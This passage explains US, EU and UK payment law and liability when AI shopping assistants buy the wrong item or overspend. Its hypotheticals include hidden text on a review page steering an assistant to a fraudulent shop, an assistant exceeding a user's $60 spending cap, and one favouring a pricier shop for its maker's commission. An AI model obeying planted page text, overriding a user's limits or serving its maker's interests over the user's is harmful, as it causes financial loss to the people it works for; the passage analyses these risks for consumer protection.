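In the United States, the user's rights depend on the payment method. Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The table draws mainly on Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps shops contest chargebacks. In a chargeback, the customer's bank reverses a card payment and takes the money back from the shop's side.

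| | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| When a payment is unauthorised | Someone else made it without actual authority, and the customer got no benefit | Someone used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit |
| Most the customer can lose on unauthorised payments | $50 if they report the problem within two business days and up to $500 after that. If they miss a 60-day deadline, there is no limit on later transfers | $50 |
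| Wrong or missing goods | No clear right under Regulation E, though card networks have their own dispute rules | A right to dispute goods the customer didn't accept or the shop didn't deliver as agreed |

Regulation E protects customers less when they give someone else access to their account. Under its official interpretation, a customer who gives a card or code to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than agreed. This liability lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card or code.

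It is unclear whether this covers AI assistants. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, takes the view that it does. On this reading, the law presumes that a payment is authorised once the consumer has supplied credentials, even if the agent does something the consumer didn't intend. Chargeflow considers the question open and found no guidance on AI agents from the responsible agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as of November 2026. The Consumer Bankers Association also says it is uncertain how existing protections apply to these payments.

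Goodwin's conclusion seems more likely even if a court decides that the interpretation covers only people. The bank could then argue that the customer made the payment personally, using a tool. A customer might do better to argue that they never handed over credentials, because a wallet that issues tokens keeps the card number from the assistant. But approving a token may itself count as giving access.

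A user who stops trusting an assistant should therefore tell the bank as well, since switching the assistant off may not count as notice.

Under Regulation Z's broader test of authority, more credit-card payments count as authorised. Credit cards may still protect the user better in practice, because the right to dispute goods doesn't depend on who authorised the payment.

### When the user wants to cancel the order

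A user might try to cancel the purchase instead of disputing the payment. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or responds to an action without a person reviewing it. Under the Act, such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about the deal, so a user generally can't cancel an order just because they never saw it.

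The Act also lets people undo some errors. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated website can cancel the order if the site gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

However, this rule covers mistakes a person makes when dealing with someone else's program, so it probably doesn't apply when the user's own assistant makes the mistake. The shop's checkout page would also usually have offered a chance to correct the order, even if only the assistant saw it.

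### European rules and their reform

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and more if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

The directive also requires strong customer authentication, meaning two independent proofs of identity, such as a fingerprint and possession of a phone. For online payments, the customer's approval must apply to a specific amount and payee. If the bank should have required strong authentication and didn't, the customer bears no loss unless they committed fraud.

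Approving each purchase with a fingerprint fits these rules well. Preset limits fit less well, because someone who allows an assistant to spend up to €200 at any of three shops hasn't approved an exact amount or payee. The shop can instead start the charge under an agreement that the customer authenticated earlier, as already happens with subscriptions. If that agreement didn't state the exact amount and the charge is higher than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask for a refund.

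In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on new payment rules that would require banks to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. This would cover some payments that the customer approved, but planted text on a shopping page is a different kind of deception.

The UK's rules come from the same directive. According to Chargeflow, the Treasury has asked whether those rules, including the ones on consent and on who bears the loss, need to change for payments by agents. Its consultation closed on 6 October 2026, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

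The European Commission has also proposed rules for the assistants themselves. Article 26 of its Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would have consumers choose whether to confirm all, some or none of the contracts an agent proposes. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that using an agent would not waive consumer rights, even for people who turned off all confirmations. They would presumably keep the existing 14-day right to return most goods bought online, which would resolve many wrong-size orders.

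The proposal excludes financial services, so it wouldn't settle who bears the loss from an unauthorised payment. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force.

### If the assistant buys the wrong size

Suppose a user in the United States asks for a pair of $80 trainers in size 8, and the assistant orders size 10. The user bears the loss at first, because the shop charges their card. The simplest remedy is to send the shoes back. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, shops keep control of returns for purchases made through the wallet, so the shop's usual policy would apply and the user might have to pay for return postage.

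If the shop doesn't accept returns, someone who paid by debit card has a weak case. The payment was probably authorised, and the shop sent what the order said. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that Regulation E provides no clear framework for cases where an agent orders the wrong item or quantity.

A user who paid by credit card could refuse the shoes and dispute the charge because they didn't accept them. The shop can reply that it delivered the size on the order. State law determines what counts as accepting goods, so the outcome could vary by state.

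The user could also ask the assistant's maker to cover the loss. If the chat contains "size 8" and the order contains "size 10", it is fairly clear where the mistake happened. But the maker's terms hold the user responsible, and few people would sue over $80. So the user will probably bear the loss unless the shop is generous about returns. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) expects many disappointed customers to try returns or chargebacks, which would also create costs for shops and card issuers.

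### If planted instructions lead it to a fraudster

Suppose the user wants a $300 camera. Hidden text on a review page steers the assistant to a fake shop, which takes the money and sends nothing.

If the user paid by credit card, they can dispute the charge on the grounds that the camera never arrived, without arguing over whether the assistant had authority to make the payment. They don't have to pay the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. If the dispute succeeds, the issuer takes the money back from the fake shop's bank, which then has to recover it from the fraudster. If the fraudster has vanished, that bank probably bears the loss, which seems fair because it accepted the fraudster as a customer.

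With a debit card, the money has already left the user's account. The card network's rules may allow a dispute over missing goods, but they don't cover bank transfers, so a user who paid that way would need to show that the transfer was unauthorised. The bank could compare the assistant to a relative who misused a borrowed card. The user could reply that the fraudster took control of the assistant much as a thief obtains an access code by deception, which Regulation E protects against. Both comparisons are plausible, and the CFPB hasn't said which one applies.

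The user's case is weaker if they approved the purchase themselves. ChatGPT Wallet shows the items and the total, then asks for a security check such as a face scan. A person who passes that check has probably authorised the payment, even if an attacker chose the shop. The confirmation step gives the user a chance to stop the fraud, but if they don't notice the fraud, their approval can make the money harder to recover.

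Whoever bears the loss might try to recover it from the assistant's maker. Google advertises filters that scan web pages for planted instructions, so the claimant could argue that Google didn't take reasonable care with them. This would be hard to prove, because even a careful company can't catch every attack. US courts are also often reluctant to allow negligence claims over purely financial losses.

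### If it exceeds a stated cap

In the grocery example, the user set a cap of $60, and six lasagnas brought the total to $102. If the wallet fails to block the payment, the user again pays first, and the dispute is mainly about the $42 above the cap.

If the assistant paid by debit card, the user would bear the whole loss under the official interpretation about relatives. The user has a better argument if the bank had agreed to enforce the cap, because failing to enforce it was the bank's own mistake.

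If the assistant paid by credit card, who bears the loss may depend on who could see the cap. If the cap existed only in the assistant's settings, the shop had no more reason to doubt the order than the fish supplier did, so the assistant arguably had apparent authority for all $102. But if the shop's payment processor had received a signed mandate with a $60 limit, the shop would have a much harder time arguing that it reasonably believed the assistant was allowed to spend more.

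It is also unsettled whether the whole payment would be unauthorised or only the excess. Both regulations exclude payments that benefit the customer, so eating the extra lasagnas would probably weaken a user's claim to a refund.

A bank that refunds the user could try to recover the money from the wallet company or the processor, depending on their contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act might also help the user. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party may be able to cancel an order containing an error the procedure would have caught. Checking a mandate could count as such a procedure, but the provision concerns errors in transmission and may not cover an assistant's bad decision.

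If the cap fails, the user could also point out that Google calls it "hard", which might support a complaint about misleading advertising, even though Google's terms make users responsible for mistakes.

### Who should pay

Visa's current rules come close to making the user liable. Chargeflow reports that the 24 October 2026 edition makes cardholders responsible for any actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider", Visa's term for a company whose agent makes payments. The best argument for this is that users choose the assistant, set its limits and know what they wanted. A bank can't easily tell whether an assistant misunderstood "size 8" or the buyer changed their mind. If banks refunded every such claim, some people would blame the assistant for purchases they regretted, which would raise prices for other customers.

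But users can't inspect or repair the assistant, and in several experiments they missed about half of its errors. Visa also requires agents to use only criteria the cardholder has set. It seems unfair to hold the cardholder responsible when an agent breaks that rule. Visa's rule doesn't include a new dispute procedure, and it can't remove rights US law gives cardholders.

Under provider liability, the assistant's maker would pay for the assistant's errors. The main argument for this is that the maker is best placed to prevent them. Google can correct a fault in how Gemini reads shoe sizes for everyone at once, while each user can check only their own order. The maker can also spread the cost across all purchases. Using invented figures, if one purchase in 500 went wrong and each mistake cost $80, the average would be 16 cents per purchase. Even a much higher error rate could be affordable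 for small purchases. But makers might respond by asking for more confirmations or refusing to use unfamiliar shops.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave this view limited support in September 2026. According to Chargeflow, he warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame, but said it was not the time for new laws about AI agents. The Center for Data Innovation wants the CFPB to establish that consumers keep their right to correct errors when they use an approved agent. That would help users, but the bank might have to pay for a mistake by the assistant's maker.

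Another approach keeps the existing liability rules and uses mandates as evidence. If the user approved size 8 and the shop sent size 10, the shop would pay. If the mandate had a $60 limit and the wallet let a $102 payment through, the wallet company would pay. If the user approved size 10 by mistake, the user would pay. This approach is attractive because banks could use these records in their existing dispute systems without waiting for new laws.

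IBM quotes two Google executives who say that mandates create a "non-repudiable audit trail", a record that the signer can't plausibly deny later. Visa requires an agent's order confirmations to remain available for at least 120 days. Ferguson has also said that audit trails show what really happened. But in a speech the same month, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller still listed liability among the unsolved problems of shopping by agents.

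A mandate still doesn't show whether the assistant understood the request or chose well. As Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A fair dispute system would therefore keep the user's original request with the mandate and give the user a copy of both.

A duty of loyalty would address losses that a spending cap wouldn't block and a bank wouldn't treat as an error. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the $199 trainers, the assistant passed over a shop selling them for $120 because the more expensive shop paid the assistant's maker a commission. The user lost $79 to the maker's conflict of interest, and under a duty of loyalty they could claim it back from the maker. Loyal Agents proposes that companies voluntarily accept defined duties of this kind. A company that builds an agent on someone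 else's model could accept them even if the model's developer didn't.

The EU proposal contains a weaker version. If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the shop, it must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase, even if the consumer has turned confirmations off. Law professor Christoph Busch, cited in CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, says the disclosure should prevent assistants from becoming "double agents". The law firm Bristows asks whether the rule covers a commission that the shop pays only after a sale. If it doesn't, much of the commission on online shopping could fall outside the rule.

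Disclosure also gives the user one more prompt to read. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises the proposed Act more generally for leaving too much responsibility with users. A full duty of loyalty would be stronger, because the company would have to put the user's interests first even if the user had clicked past a warning. But it wouldn't cover an honest mistake about a shoe size, and a user might find it very hard to prove that a commission influenced the model's choice.
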